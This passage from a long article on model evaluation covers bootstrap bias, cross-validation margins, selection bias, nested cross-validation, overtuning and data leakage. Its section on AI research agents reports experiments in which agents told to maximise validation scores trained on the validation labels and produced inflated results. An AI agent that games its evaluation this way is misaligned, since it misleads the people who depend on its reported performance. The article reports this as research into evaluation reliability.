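The bootstrap correction fails, however, for models that memorise their training data, a weakness that doesn't show with logistic regression on a few predictors. Step 4 tests the new model on the original patients, about 63% of whom were in its training data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the model is a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which always scores 100% on its own training data. Each refitted model gets right the 63% of original patients it was trained on and half of the remaining 37%, or about 82% altogether. The estimated optimism is 18 points and the corrected accuracy is 82%, while the true accuracy is 50%, which is about what cross-validation would give. Some versions of the bootstrap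 remove the overlap by scoring each refitted model only on the patients missing from its resample. The medical statisticians recommend resampling, and for flexible models cross-validation is a safer way to do it than this correction.

### The case for a locked test set

Resampling gives a reliable accuracy estimate only if it repeats every step in which the analyst used the outcomes. Suppose an analyst plots the data for all 300 patients, notices that one blood marker separates the sick from the healthy, drops the other markers and then cross-validates. The score will be too high because the patients in every fold helped to choose the marker, and no program can repeat a choice the analyst made by looking at a plot. If the analyst sets aside a test set before looking at the data, such choices can't inflate the score on it, even if the analyst has forgotten making them.

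Most researchers who resample seem to forget some modelling steps or fail to repeat them. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* covers 308 models, of which 110 had been cross-validated and 38 bootstrapped. Only 25 of the 110 and 9 of the 38 met the reviewers' standard, which was to repeat all selection and tuning inside the resampling or to fix the predictors in advance. The reviewers still agree with Harrell and Steyerberg about splitting, which they counted as the main source of poor validation (84 of the 233 models with any internal validation). But their figures show that researchers often don't resample the way medical statisticians recommend.

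The one advantage Harrell grants to a test set is that a third party can also keep it. This prevents the analyst from splitting the data again after a bad result, because the analyst has to send predictions to whoever holds the test labels. Varoquaux, whose brain imaging study comes next, mentions a similar safeguard in clinical trials, where the statistician often works without knowing some of the labels.

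Finally, the margin of error for a held-out test set is simple to compute, because the ordinary standard-error formula needs no correction for shared training data. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues say this is why hold-out intervals, though wide, did well in their benchmark.

Even Collins and colleagues accept a split when a model, such as a large neural network, takes too long to refit hundreds of times, or when datasets can't legally be pooled. In both cases they want the development and test sets to be very large.

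### Error bars in small brain-imaging studies

Cross-validation also has a margin of error, which small studies often understate. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected the sample sizes of 642 brain-imaging studies and found a median of 89. In 1,000 simulations at each sample size, he then generated two classes that a linear classifier could separate with about 75% accuracy, cross-validated the classifier, and compared the score with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. The table gives the 90% margin of error that the usual formula estimates from the spread across folds, and the margin that actually contained 90% of the errors.

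| Cases | Leave-one-out: formula | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: formula | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Averaging over 50 random splits, each with 20% of the cases held out for testing, gave somewhat more accurate scores than leave-one-out. It also made the formula much worse, because the formula treats the 50 overlapping test sets as independent. As a rule of thumb, Varoquaux suggests margins of 15, 10, 6 and 3 points for the four sample sizes, and wider margins if the cases are correlated or the classifier is unstable.

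Real brain scans gave similar results, with errors of at least ten points in either direction. In a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia, the organisers scored every entry on two held-out test sets, of 30 and 28 people, and the gaps between each entry's two scores implied errors of around 15 points. This suggests that holding out a test set from a small sample doesn't solve the problem. Most of the error comes from the small number of people scored, and a split makes that number smaller.

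When margins of error are wide, a researcher who tries several analysis pipelines and publishes the best could also report an effect that doesn't exist. Varoquaux took scans from a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should beat 50%. When he ran almost 50 standard pipelines on all 12 sessions, their cross-validated scores ranged from 44% to 52%, but with four sessions the best reached 71%. In the published studies, accuracy tends to fall as the sample grows. Selective publication would produce that pattern, although large studies also tend to include more varied patients, who may be harder to classify.

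Later work has confirmed the main finding. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of methods for predicting the biological activity of chemicals, adapted Varoquaux's simulations to the area under the ROC curve, which is equivalent to the c statistic when there are two classes. The usual error bars were again often too narrow, even with well-behaved artificial data and equal folds. The benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues has since provided tested methods for computing a wider interval, which Varoquaux did not have.

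### Three hundred patients, both ways

To apply these findings, suppose a study has 300 patients and a model that is right about 85% of the time. The margins of error below are for 95% confidence.

| Plan | Patients fitting the final model | Patients scored | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 100 | 200 | 100 | ±7.0 |
| Hold out 30 | 270 | 30 | ±12.8 |
| Cross-validate all, usual formula | 300 | 300 | ±4.0 |
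| Cross-validate all, widened by 1.4 | 300 | 300 | ±5.8 |
| Cross-validate all, widened by 1.6 | 300 | 300 | ±6.6 |

The factor of 1.4 is the ratio of actual to nominal error for leave-one-out with 300 cases in Varoquaux's simulation. The factor of 1.6 comes from Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's hard problem with 1,000 features. Neither was measured on this study's patients, so the true factor could lie outside that range. Cross-validation scores three times as many patients as the 100-patient test set, so it keeps its advantage as long as the factor is below √3, or about 1.7.

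Cross-validation's advantage in precision is therefore smaller than the nominal three points, perhaps one. Cross-validation also produces a better model, because the model is fitted to all 300 patients. On the learning curve used earlier, 0.90 − 1/√n, going from 200 to 300 training cases adds 1.3 points of accuracy. An analyst who holds out 100 patients can recover that gain only by refitting to all 300, which leaves the final model untested.

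A single choice that isn't repeated in every fold can easily distort the estimate by more than this. In Varoquaux's experiment with the swapped labels, the best pipeline on four sessions scored 21 points too high. If a program can rerun the whole analysis in every fold, with any tuning nested inside, it is better to use all 300 patients for cross-validation. If people made choices by looking at the data, or if sceptical outsiders need convincing, the 100-patient test set is better despite its wider margin, provided somebody else holds the labels.

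### Does cross-validation beat the training score?

In *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, Garud Iyengar, Henry Lam and Tianyu Wang compare cross-validation with in-sample evaluation, which scores a model on its own training data. They prove that, for a wide class of models, K-fold cross-validation is no better than in-sample evaluation in large samples, either in the size of its bias or in how often its intervals contain the true value.

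A bias becomes negligible as the sample size n grows if it shrinks faster than the margin of error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A model's predictions differ from what it would predict with unlimited data partly because of the particular cases in the sample and partly because of systematic error, as when a method averages over neighbours that are too far away. Suppose the first part shrinks like n⁻ᵛ and the second like n⁻ᵇ. In-sample scores are too optimistic, and their bias shrinks like n⁻²ᵛ. K-fold scores are too pessimistic because the model learns from fewer cases, which affects both parts, so their bias shrinks at the slower of n⁻²ᵛ and n⁻²ᵇ.

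For ridge regression with a fixed number of features, both parts shrink quickly, and either method works. For nearest-neighbour methods, if the number of neighbours grows faster than √n, the in-sample interval becomes valid while the K-fold interval can fail. If it grows more slowly, both can fail, and only leave-one-out remains valid. The simulations follow this pattern. The table shows how often their 90% intervals contained the true error.

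| Model | Cases | In-sample | Five-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1,200 | 77% | 55% | 78% |
| Ridge regression | 4,800 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Nearest neighbours, many | 2,400 | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours, many | 9,600 | 88% | 61% | 88% |
| Random forest, tiny subsamples | 2,400 | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Random forest, tiny subsamples | 9,600 | 85% | 42% | 90% |
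| Nearest neighbours, few | 2,400 | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Nearest neighbours, few | 9,600 | 0% | 66% | 89% |

The last two rows come from a portfolio-choice problem and the others from regression. "Few" neighbours here still means about 20 of the 2,400 cases, yet the in-sample interval never contained the true value. The forests are also unusual because each tree was trained on only about 22 of the 2,400 cases, which limited how much it could memorise. A standard forest grows each tree on a resample as large as the dataset, and its training score is often close to perfect whatever its real accuracy.

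The theory also requires a smooth loss, such as squared error, which excludes plain right-or-wrong accuracy. It assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows, and it covers evaluating one model rather than choosing among several. Iyengar, Lam and Wang add that K-fold's pessimistic bias may be desirable when a mistake would have serious consequences.

For large samples and stable models, their result fits the claim by Collins and colleagues that the training score eventually becomes good enough. It offers little to a study of 300 patients, because the smallest regression samples they simulated had 600 cases, and even then the in-sample intervals contained the true value only 74% to 81% of the time. Leave-one-out intervals were hardly better, at 77% to 82%.

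## Why is the cross-validated score of the best model too high?

Analysts usually cross-validate many hyperparameter settings, keep the one with the best score, and often report that score as the model's accuracy. It is usually too high, even when each individual score is an unbiased estimate, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably high partly by luck. Statisticians call this overestimation selection bias.

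### The best of fifty settings

Suppose an analyst tries 50 settings on 400 cases, and each produces a model that is right 80% of the time on new cases. The formula for independent cases gives each cross-validated score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors in the 50 scores are independent, the best score therefore averages 80 + 2.25 × 2, or 84.5%. The analyst will think that tuning raised accuracy by more than four points, although it had no effect.

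*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a simpler argument that also assumes independent errors but doesn't need the normal distribution. If each score is as likely to be too low as too high, all K scores are too low with probability (1/2)ᴷ. The best score is therefore too high with probability 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is 97% for five settings.

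The next table shows how many points too high the best score is, on average, when every setting has a true accuracy of 80% and the errors are independent.

| Settings tried | 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,600 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The normal approximation makes the 13.0 about a point too high. Trying 1,000 settings instead of 50 raises the excess by less than half, while having a quarter as many cases doubles it, so small data sets are a bigger danger than long searches.

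The errors in different settings' scores are rarely independent, because the analyst scores every setting on the same cases. A decision tree of depth six and one of depth seven make mostly the same mistakes, so an easy set of cases raises both scores together. This shared error is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, so on average only the error that differs between settings inflates the best score. If the errors in any two scores have correlation r, the excess is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors.

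For two models that are both 80% accurate, the correlation r equals 1 − d/0.32, where d is the share of cases that exactly one of them gets right. If d is 8%, r is 0.75 and the excess for 50 settings falls from 4.5 points to 2.2. If d is 3.2%, the excess falls to 1.4 points. Such similarity is common in practice. Horia Mania and others argued in 2019 that the models people submit in realistic projects make very similar predictions, and proved that such agreement limits overfitting (cited in Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*).

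Settings are rarely equally good either. If one were truly 90% accurate and the other 49 were 80% accurate, the better one would be chosen nearly every time and its score would have almost no excess, because luck would rarely affect the choice. The excess is largest when the candidates are nearly tied, which is also when the analyst's choice matters least.

The score on a test set that wasn't used to choose the model isn't inflated in this way. If the analyst scores the winner on 400 fresh cases, the result will average 80%, and choosing the best-scoring model fully explains the drop from 84.5%. But if the analyst scores all 50 models on the test set and keeps the best, its test score will average 84.5% too.

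### Tuning on data without signal

Varma and Simon measured the excess using simulated data, for which they knew the true accuracy. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples split evenly between two classes and 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements. The classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

They tuned two classifiers on each data set. The first, shrunken centroids, pulls the average profile of each class towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. Varma and Simon chose its one hyperparameter, the strength of the pull, by ten-fold cross-validation. The second was a support vector machine with two hyperparameters, which they chose from a grid by leave-one-out cross-validation. It used only the three most promising features, selected again in every fold because selecting them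 beforehand would have inflated the scores through leakage. They then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

| Classifier | Mean cross-validated error at the best setting | Mean true error | Data sets on which the score was over 20 points too good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

A researcher with one of these data sets would quite often have had a publishable result. With shrunken centroids, the cross-validated error was below 30% on 18.5% of the data sets. For the support vector machine, this share is 38% in the paper's abstract but 22.2% in its results table. The lower figure fits better with the 25.3% in the last column, since a score more than 20 points too good means an error below about 30%.

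Choosing between algorithms has the same effect as choosing between settings. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, imitated a researcher who tries many methods and publishes the best result. They created 124 variants of ten standard methods by changing how genes were selected and which fixed settings were used. They then shuffled the class labels in real gene data from colon and prostate cancer studies 20 times, to destroy any relationship between genes and labels, and cross-validated every variant. The lowest error among the 124 had a median of 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data.

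The colon figure is less dramatic than it looks, because that data set has 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, so always guessing "tumour" gives an error of 35%. Still, some methods included correct hyperparameter tuning, by cross-validation inside each training part, and this could not prevent the bias from then picking the best of the 124 results. Boulesteix and Strobl call it unacceptable to present only the best result.

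### Nested cross-validation

An analyst who has no separate test set can still get an honest score by treating the tuning as part of the training. Nested cross-validation repeats all of the tuning inside each training part. With 400 cases, 50 settings and five folds at both levels, it works like this:

1. Divide the 400 cases into five outer folds of 80.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining 320 cases into five inner folds of 64.
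3. Cross-validate all 50 settings on the inner folds, which takes 250 fits, and pick the setting with the best inner score.
4. Fit a model with that setting to all 320 cases and score it on the 80 set aside.
5. Do the same for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

Each outer fold takes 251 fits, so the whole procedure takes 1,255. It doesn't produce a model to use, so the analyst tunes once more on all 400 cases, which takes another 251 fits. Ordinary tuning needs only those last 251, so nesting multiplies the number of fits by six.

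The analyst chooses each setting without using the 80 cases in the outer fold that tests it, so the outer scores have no selection bias. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* confirms this in a simulation study of models that predict chemical properties, and calls the inner scores "untrustworthy" as estimates of error.

The outer score evaluates the whole procedure, not any one setting. Tuning may well select a different setting in each of the five outer folds, and the final model may use none of them. The score estimates how accurate a model will be if the analyst takes 320 cases from this population, tunes over these 50 settings, and fits a model with the best one. As with ordinary cross-validation, it is slightly pessimistic for a model fitted to all 400 cases.

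In Varma and Simon's experiments, nested cross-validation removed the optimism. For shrunken centroids on data without signal, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, while the true error was 50.0%. For the support vector machine, on data where ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, the estimate averaged 35.3%, while the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't explain the first, because a smaller training set does no harm when there is no signal. A more likely cause is their use of leave-one-out for the outer loop. Removing one sample from two classes of 20 leaves its class in the minority, so a classifier that leans towards the larger class will tend to misclassify the removed sample.

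Nested cross-validation prevents selection bias only from choices made in the inner loop. If an analyst runs it separately for each of 12 algorithms and reports the highest score, that score still tends to be too high because it was picked as the best of 12. The analyst can avoid this by letting the inner loop choose the algorithm along with the other settings.

The idea is older than its current name. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Varma and Simon's procedure is the same as one that Stone had described in 1974 as the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". (The Bates interval, which its inventors also called nested cross-validation, doesn't choose between settings, so it won't remove the excess from a tuned score.)

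### When the choice itself overfits

In the example with 50 equally good settings, the reported score was wrong, but the chosen model was as good as any other. When settings differ in quality, luck can also lead the analyst to choose a worse one. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that the resulting loss in performance can be considerable.

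They first used artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on each set, adjusting its hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validated error. The cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error, on average, fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. This is the usual pattern of overfitting, but it occurred in the choice of hyperparameters, where many analysts assume cross-validation protects them.

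Cawley and Talbot then used 13 standard benchmark data sets, most of them split into training and test cases in 100 different ways. Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, predicts a case's class from its similarity to the training cases. The simple version has two hyperparameters, one for the strength of a penalty and one for how quickly similarity fades with distance. The flexible version has a separate distance scale for every feature, so it needs 14 hyperparameters for heart-disease data with 13 features.

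The simple version had a significantly lower test error than the flexible one on most of the 13 data sets, and the flexible version did clearly better on only one. With perfect tuning, the flexible version could never do worse, because the simple version is a special case of it. But its extra hyperparameters gave the search more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. On the heart data, the flexible version had a lower total squared error in cross-validation (37.0 against 42.6) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

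Cawley and Talbot conclude that a score used to choose a model's settings needs different qualities from a score used to report its accuracy. A score that is five points too low for every setting still identifies the best one, but a score that is right on average and varies a lot from sample to sample often leads to a bad choice. Low variance therefore matters at least as much as lack of bias when choosing settings. They suggest the remedies that already work against overfitting in training, such as penalties, stopping the search early, and averaging over several settings.

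### When biased scores change the ranking

Cawley and Talbot tested whether selection bias raises the scores of all compared algorithms equally, using a shortcut that many published studies had applied to the same 13 benchmarks. Researchers in those studies tuned on only the first five splits, took the median of the five values for each hyperparameter, and used it for all 100 splits. This saved computing time, but some test cases from later splits had already influenced the tuning.

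They compared three classifiers by their average rank over the 13 data sets, where 1 is best:

| Protocol | Kernel ridge regression | Gaussian process | Kernel logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned afresh on every split | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Shortcut for ridge regression only | 1.23 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Shortcut for all three | 1.54 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

With proper tuning, the three methods performed about equally well. When only ridge regression was tuned with the shortcut, it appeared significantly better than the others. This could happen when a researcher takes the results for competing methods from another paper. When all three were tuned with the shortcut, ridge regression still appeared better, but not significantly.

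Reusing test cases was only part of the cause. The shortcut's advantage persisted on artificial data with separate test sets, because the median of five tuned values is steadier than any one of them. A user with one data set gets only one tuned value. The shortcut therefore helps unstable tuning methods most. When Cawley and Talbot deliberately made ridge regression's tuning unreliable, it ranked lower under the fair protocol, but the shortcut hid the problem.

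They also measured a more common mistake: tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating with the chosen setting. This gave a lower error estimate than nested cross-validation on all 13 data sets, by 1.2 points on breast cancer data, 0.5 on thyroid data and less than a third of a point on the other 11. These differences are much smaller than the 4.5 points in the example, as expected with two hyperparameters and neighbouring settings that make similar predictions. But the differences between good algorithms are often just as small, so a bias of this size can change which one ranks first.

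### Do analysts need nesting just to choose a classifier?

Cawley later helped to show that analysts can often do without nested cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, considered a practitioner who wants the best classifier for one problem and doesn't need to publish its accuracy. Flat cross-validation, as they call it, takes less computation. The practitioner tunes each algorithm by cross-validation and picks the one with the highest score after tuning. All the scores are too high, but if they are too high by similar amounts, the best algorithm still has the highest score.

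They compared flat and nested selection on 115 real two-class data sets, using 12 algorithms. They split each data set in half six times, used each method to select an algorithm on one half, and measured that algorithm's accuracy on the other half. When choosing among all 12 algorithms, the two methods selected the same one 62% of the time, compared with the 8% expected from random choices. When choosing among the three strongest (random forests, gradient boosting and a support vector machine), they selected the same one 71% of the time.

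When cross-validation with and without nesting selected different algorithms, the choice usually made little difference to accuracy. Wainer and Cawley compared the difference in accuracy between the two algorithms with the nested score's error, measured against accuracy on the other half of the data. The difference was on average 0.4 points smaller than the error. Because that error is noise, the comparison can't rule out a small but consistent advantage for nesting, but a practitioner with one data set would hardly notice such an advantage. Always using a random forest, without comparing algorithms, did reduce accuracy noticeably.

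None of the 12 algorithms Wainer and Cawley tested had more than three hyperparameters, and they are less confident in their conclusion when some candidates have many more hyperparameters than others, as in the earlier experiment with separate scales for every feature. Their conclusion also applies only to choosing an algorithm to use. A scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another can't rely on flat scores. Averaged over all the data sets, gradient boosting came first and random forests third by flat scores, but the two swapped places by nested scores. Wainer and Cawley suspect that gradient boosting benefited from having one more hyperparameter to tune.

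The 1,255 extra fits are therefore usually unnecessary for choosing a model, but reporting an accuracy estimate as well requires either those fits or a test set that wasn't used to choose the model.

### Overtuning

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) uses seven published collections of tuning runs to examine how often tuning leaves the analyst with a worse model. Each run tested many settings of one algorithm on one data set, chosen at random or from a fixed grid, and recorded a validation score and a separate test score for each setting.

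During a run, the current leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the current leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader so far. To compare different problems, they divide this by the largest improvement in test error that any leader has made over the first or default setting. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final leader has 16%. The overtuning is one point, and the relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2, so the search lost a fifth of what it had gained. If the final leader has 21% instead, the relative overtuning is 6/5, or 1.2. A value above 1 means the analyst would have done better to keep the first setting.

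Overtuning is different from an inflated validation score. If the leader scores 90% in validation and 85% on the test, the validation score is misleading, but the choice is still fine if no earlier leader did better on the test. Schneider and colleagues call the gap between the two scores "meta-overfitting" and show that it is necessary for overtuning but often occurs alone.

About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. It was above 1 in about 10% of runs, which means tuning ended with a worse model than the first or default setting. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first setting by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1 for accuracy), because dividing by such a small number makes the ratio meaningless. Some of those runs may also have ended slightly worse than they began.

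Overtuning varied widely between the collections. One, for simple neural networks, had almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs had some, and more than 15% ended worse than they began. One of these two varied the conditions systematically across 14,400 runs of 500 settings each. There, using five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split lowered the odds of overtuning by 38%, and having 5,000 cases instead of 500 lowered them by 47%. Flexible algorithms were more vulnerable, and the odds for the boosted-tree program CatBoost were five times those for a penalised linear model.

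In the same runs, the penalised linear model with 500 cases and a single split had a final validation accuracy about three points higher than its test accuracy. With 100 validation cases in that split, the excess would have been more than ten points for 500 equally good settings with 80% accuracy and independent errors. Much of the difference between these two excesses arises because the settings made similar predictions and some were really better than others. Refitting the model to all 500 cases before the test also narrowed the gap. Repeated cross-validation reduced the gap by 2.8 points on average across the algorithms and measures in the study.

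### AI agents that search for models

AI agents can now do this kind of search. They write training code, run it, check the validation score and revise the code, sometimes hundreds of times. An agent can try far more models than a human analyst, so its best validation score might be especially misleading.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested agents on 22 Kaggle contests from the benchmark MLE-bench. The agents searched for 24 hours per contest, guided by validation scores, and submitted the solution with the best validation score. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of its attempts. The medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method, if the researchers had picked each agent's final solution by its test score.

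That is an upper limit on what better selection could gain. The solution with the best test score is the best of many, so part of its lead is luck on the test cases, which no selection method could predict without using the test results.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, ran a newer agent on 30 contests for up to 72 hours. It measured success by percentile rank, the share of human competitors a solution would have beaten. In one condition, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the other, the researchers fixed the splits in advance, hid the validation labels, computed the scores themselves, and chose the final solution using another hidden part of the data.

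| Evaluation | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden splits | 71.8 | 76.0 |

(The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points in the table but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text.) Two more days of searching helped only with fixed splits. The final choice still scored about four points below the solution with the best test score.

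Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the earlier failures on noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the validation data. Their best evidence is that it made little difference whether they chose the final solution using the data that had guided the search or data the search had not used. They mention lucky splits and bugs, including scoring code that reported perfect results whatever the data. The effect of picking the highest score supports the point about lucky splits. When each candidate is scored on its own split, the errors in the candidates' scores are less correlated, so the winner's score is too high by a larger amount.

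But fresh splits are probably not the whole explanation. In the data that Schneider and colleagues analysed, drawing a new split for every setting widened the gap between validation and test scores, but it led to slightly better choices for single splits scored by the area under the ROC curve. The hidden protocol also stopped agents from scoring themselves, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the splits.

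Bertran and colleagues found hardly any overfitting in ordinary use. Their agents, which used Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks, including image classification, census data and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. Scores on a hidden holdout set closely followed the validation scores throughout. The sizes of the validation sets explain much of this. The smallest had 5,000 cases, which gives a standard error of less than 0.6 points for a model with 80% accuracy. Even with 500 equally good candidates and independent errors, the best score would be only 1.7 points too high.

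An agent that learns from its scores could in principle do more harm than this, because it can aim its next attempt at whatever raised the last score. Bertran and colleagues limited this by running the tasks again and telling the agent only whether each model had beaten the previous best. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement, so the agent could have produced no more than 14 million different models. For 5,000 cases, a standard bound that covers all of these models at once puts the validation accuracy within 4.7 points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The observed gaps on the classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points, and the agents did at least as well on the holdout sets as when they saw the full scores.

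Overfitting did appear when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. They made some of the tasks easier to exploit by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. Of the 102 record-setting models they checked, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than their holdout result. A fresh agent given only the training data and a short description of the method could not reproduce any of those 38 results. Many of the agents had trained their models on the validation examples and their labels.

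## How does information from the test data leak into training?

Some of the agents in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues trained on the validation labels, the very answers they were meant to predict. Most leaks are accidental and harder to notice. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) define leakage as the introduction of information about the target, meaning the label, "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimate depends on whether the model would have it when making a prediction. A model that diagnoses new patients won't have their diagnoses, or anything computed from them, so it shouldn't have that information about the test patients either.

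Leaks often come from steps that analysts think of as preparation, such as filling in missing values or choosing features. The results of these steps depend on the data, just as a fitted model does. The cases the analyst uses for them determine whether they distort the cross-validated score, the test score or both. In the earlier example, the analyst sets aside 50 of 250 cases for testing and cross-validates the other 200 in five folds.

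| Cases used for the preparatory step | Cross-validated score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| All 250 | Distorted | Distorted |
| The 200 training cases, before making the folds | Distorted | Sound |
| Only the cases that train each model | Sound | Sound |

In the middle row, the cross-validated score is usually much higher than the test score, so the analyst can detect the leak by comparing the two. In the top row, both scores are wrong in the same way, so they may agree closely and reassure the analyst.

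### Five thousand random features

The standard demonstration comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. It uses 50 simulated cases, 25 in each class, with 5,000 random features that are unrelated to the classes, so any classifier has a true error of 50%. The analyst keeps the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels, then cross-validates a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on them. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validated error was about 3%.

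With 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The strongest 100 of 5,000 such correlations all exceed about 0.33 in absolute value and average 0.37. They arise by chance in this sample, but they hold across all 50 cases, including any the analyst later holds out as a fold.

The distance between two cases is the sum of their squared differences over 100 features. For features picked at random, it averages 200. For the selected features, it averages about 175 when the two cases belong to the same class and 225 when they don't, so the nearest neighbour of a held-out case nearly always has the right label. A new case is no closer on average to one class than to the other, so the classifier does no better than chance on it.

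The course slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* use logistic regression in the same example and report a cross-validated error of zero. The difference is probably due to the classifier, because a linear model combines 100 weak accidental signals more efficiently than one-nearest-neighbour does.

Collecting more data shrinks this leak only slowly. Suppose the analyst again keeps 100 of 5,000 random features and uses a simple linear classifier that weights each feature by the difference between its class averages. The cross-validated error would be roughly 15% with 500 cases and 37% with 5,000, when the true error is 50%. Chance would rarely move a score based on 5,000 cases by more than 1.4 points, so it can't explain the remaining 13-point gap.

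Selecting the 100 features again for each fold, using only the cases that train that fold's model, brings the cross-validated error back to about 50%. A test set separated before the selection also gives the right answer. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* includes a similar example on random data, in which selecting features after the split gives an accuracy of exactly 0.5.

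### Genes chosen on all the samples

Cancer researchers made the same mistake with real data. Around 2000, they began to classify tumours by the activity of thousands of genes, measured in a few dozen tissue samples. Several teams reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan checked these results in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (2002). They used two public data sets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes.

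One of the teams, led by Xiong, used test sets but chose the genes on all the samples before splitting them, so the test samples influenced the selection. The team then split the samples at random into training and test parts 200 times and averaged the test error. With three genes, the average error was 10.7% for the colon data and zero for leukaemia. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection inside every fold, they estimated errors of about 15% and 5%.

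The next table compares cross-validation inside and outside the gene selection. The analyst adds genes one at a time to Fisher's rule, a classical linear classifier, but starts the support vector machine with all the genes and discards the least useful.

| Data and classifier | Error with genes chosen on all samples | Error with genes chosen again in every fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, Fisher's rule | 6.5% | about 15% |
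| Leukaemia, Fisher's rule | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon with shuffled labels, support vector machine | close to 0% | 40–45% |

The 6.5% and the first zero come from using only three genes, while the corrected colon error levels off at about 15% with more than seven. For the last row, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the colon labels 20 times, which broke any connection between the labels and the genes. The leaky procedure still found 128 genes that seemed to separate the classes almost perfectly.

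They also tested the support vector machine on properly separated samples. They split the colon data into halves of 31, chose genes and fitted the model on one half, and scored the other, 50 times over. The average test error never fell below 15%, and its minimum was 17.5%, with 26 genes. (Ambroise and McLachlan call the distortion selection bias, but it arises before anyone compares models, so it would be there even if the analyst tried only one.)

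Leaks can also spoil a comparison between predictors. The course slides give an example using the 78 patients whose data were used to develop Mammaprint, the breast cancer classifier whose early results Steyerberg criticised. The researchers had picked 70 of 4,918 genes for their correlation with these patients' outcomes and combined them into a yes-or-no prediction. In a logistic regression on the same patients that also includes clinical measurements such as age and tumour size, this prediction has a coefficient of 4.1, which means it multiplies the odds of the outcome by 60.

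For a fairer comparison, the analyst divides the patients into 13 groups of six and predicts each group's outcomes with genes chosen using the other 12 groups. The predictor's coefficient falls to 1.5, a value that multiplies the odds by less than five. The earlier comparison was unfair to the clinical measurements because the gene predictor had been built using the same outcomes it was predicting.

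### Scaling and filling in missing values

Unlike choosing features by their correlation with the label, many preparatory steps use only the features, such as subtracting each feature's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, or dropping features that hardly vary. Analysts commonly run these steps on all the data and consider this harmless.

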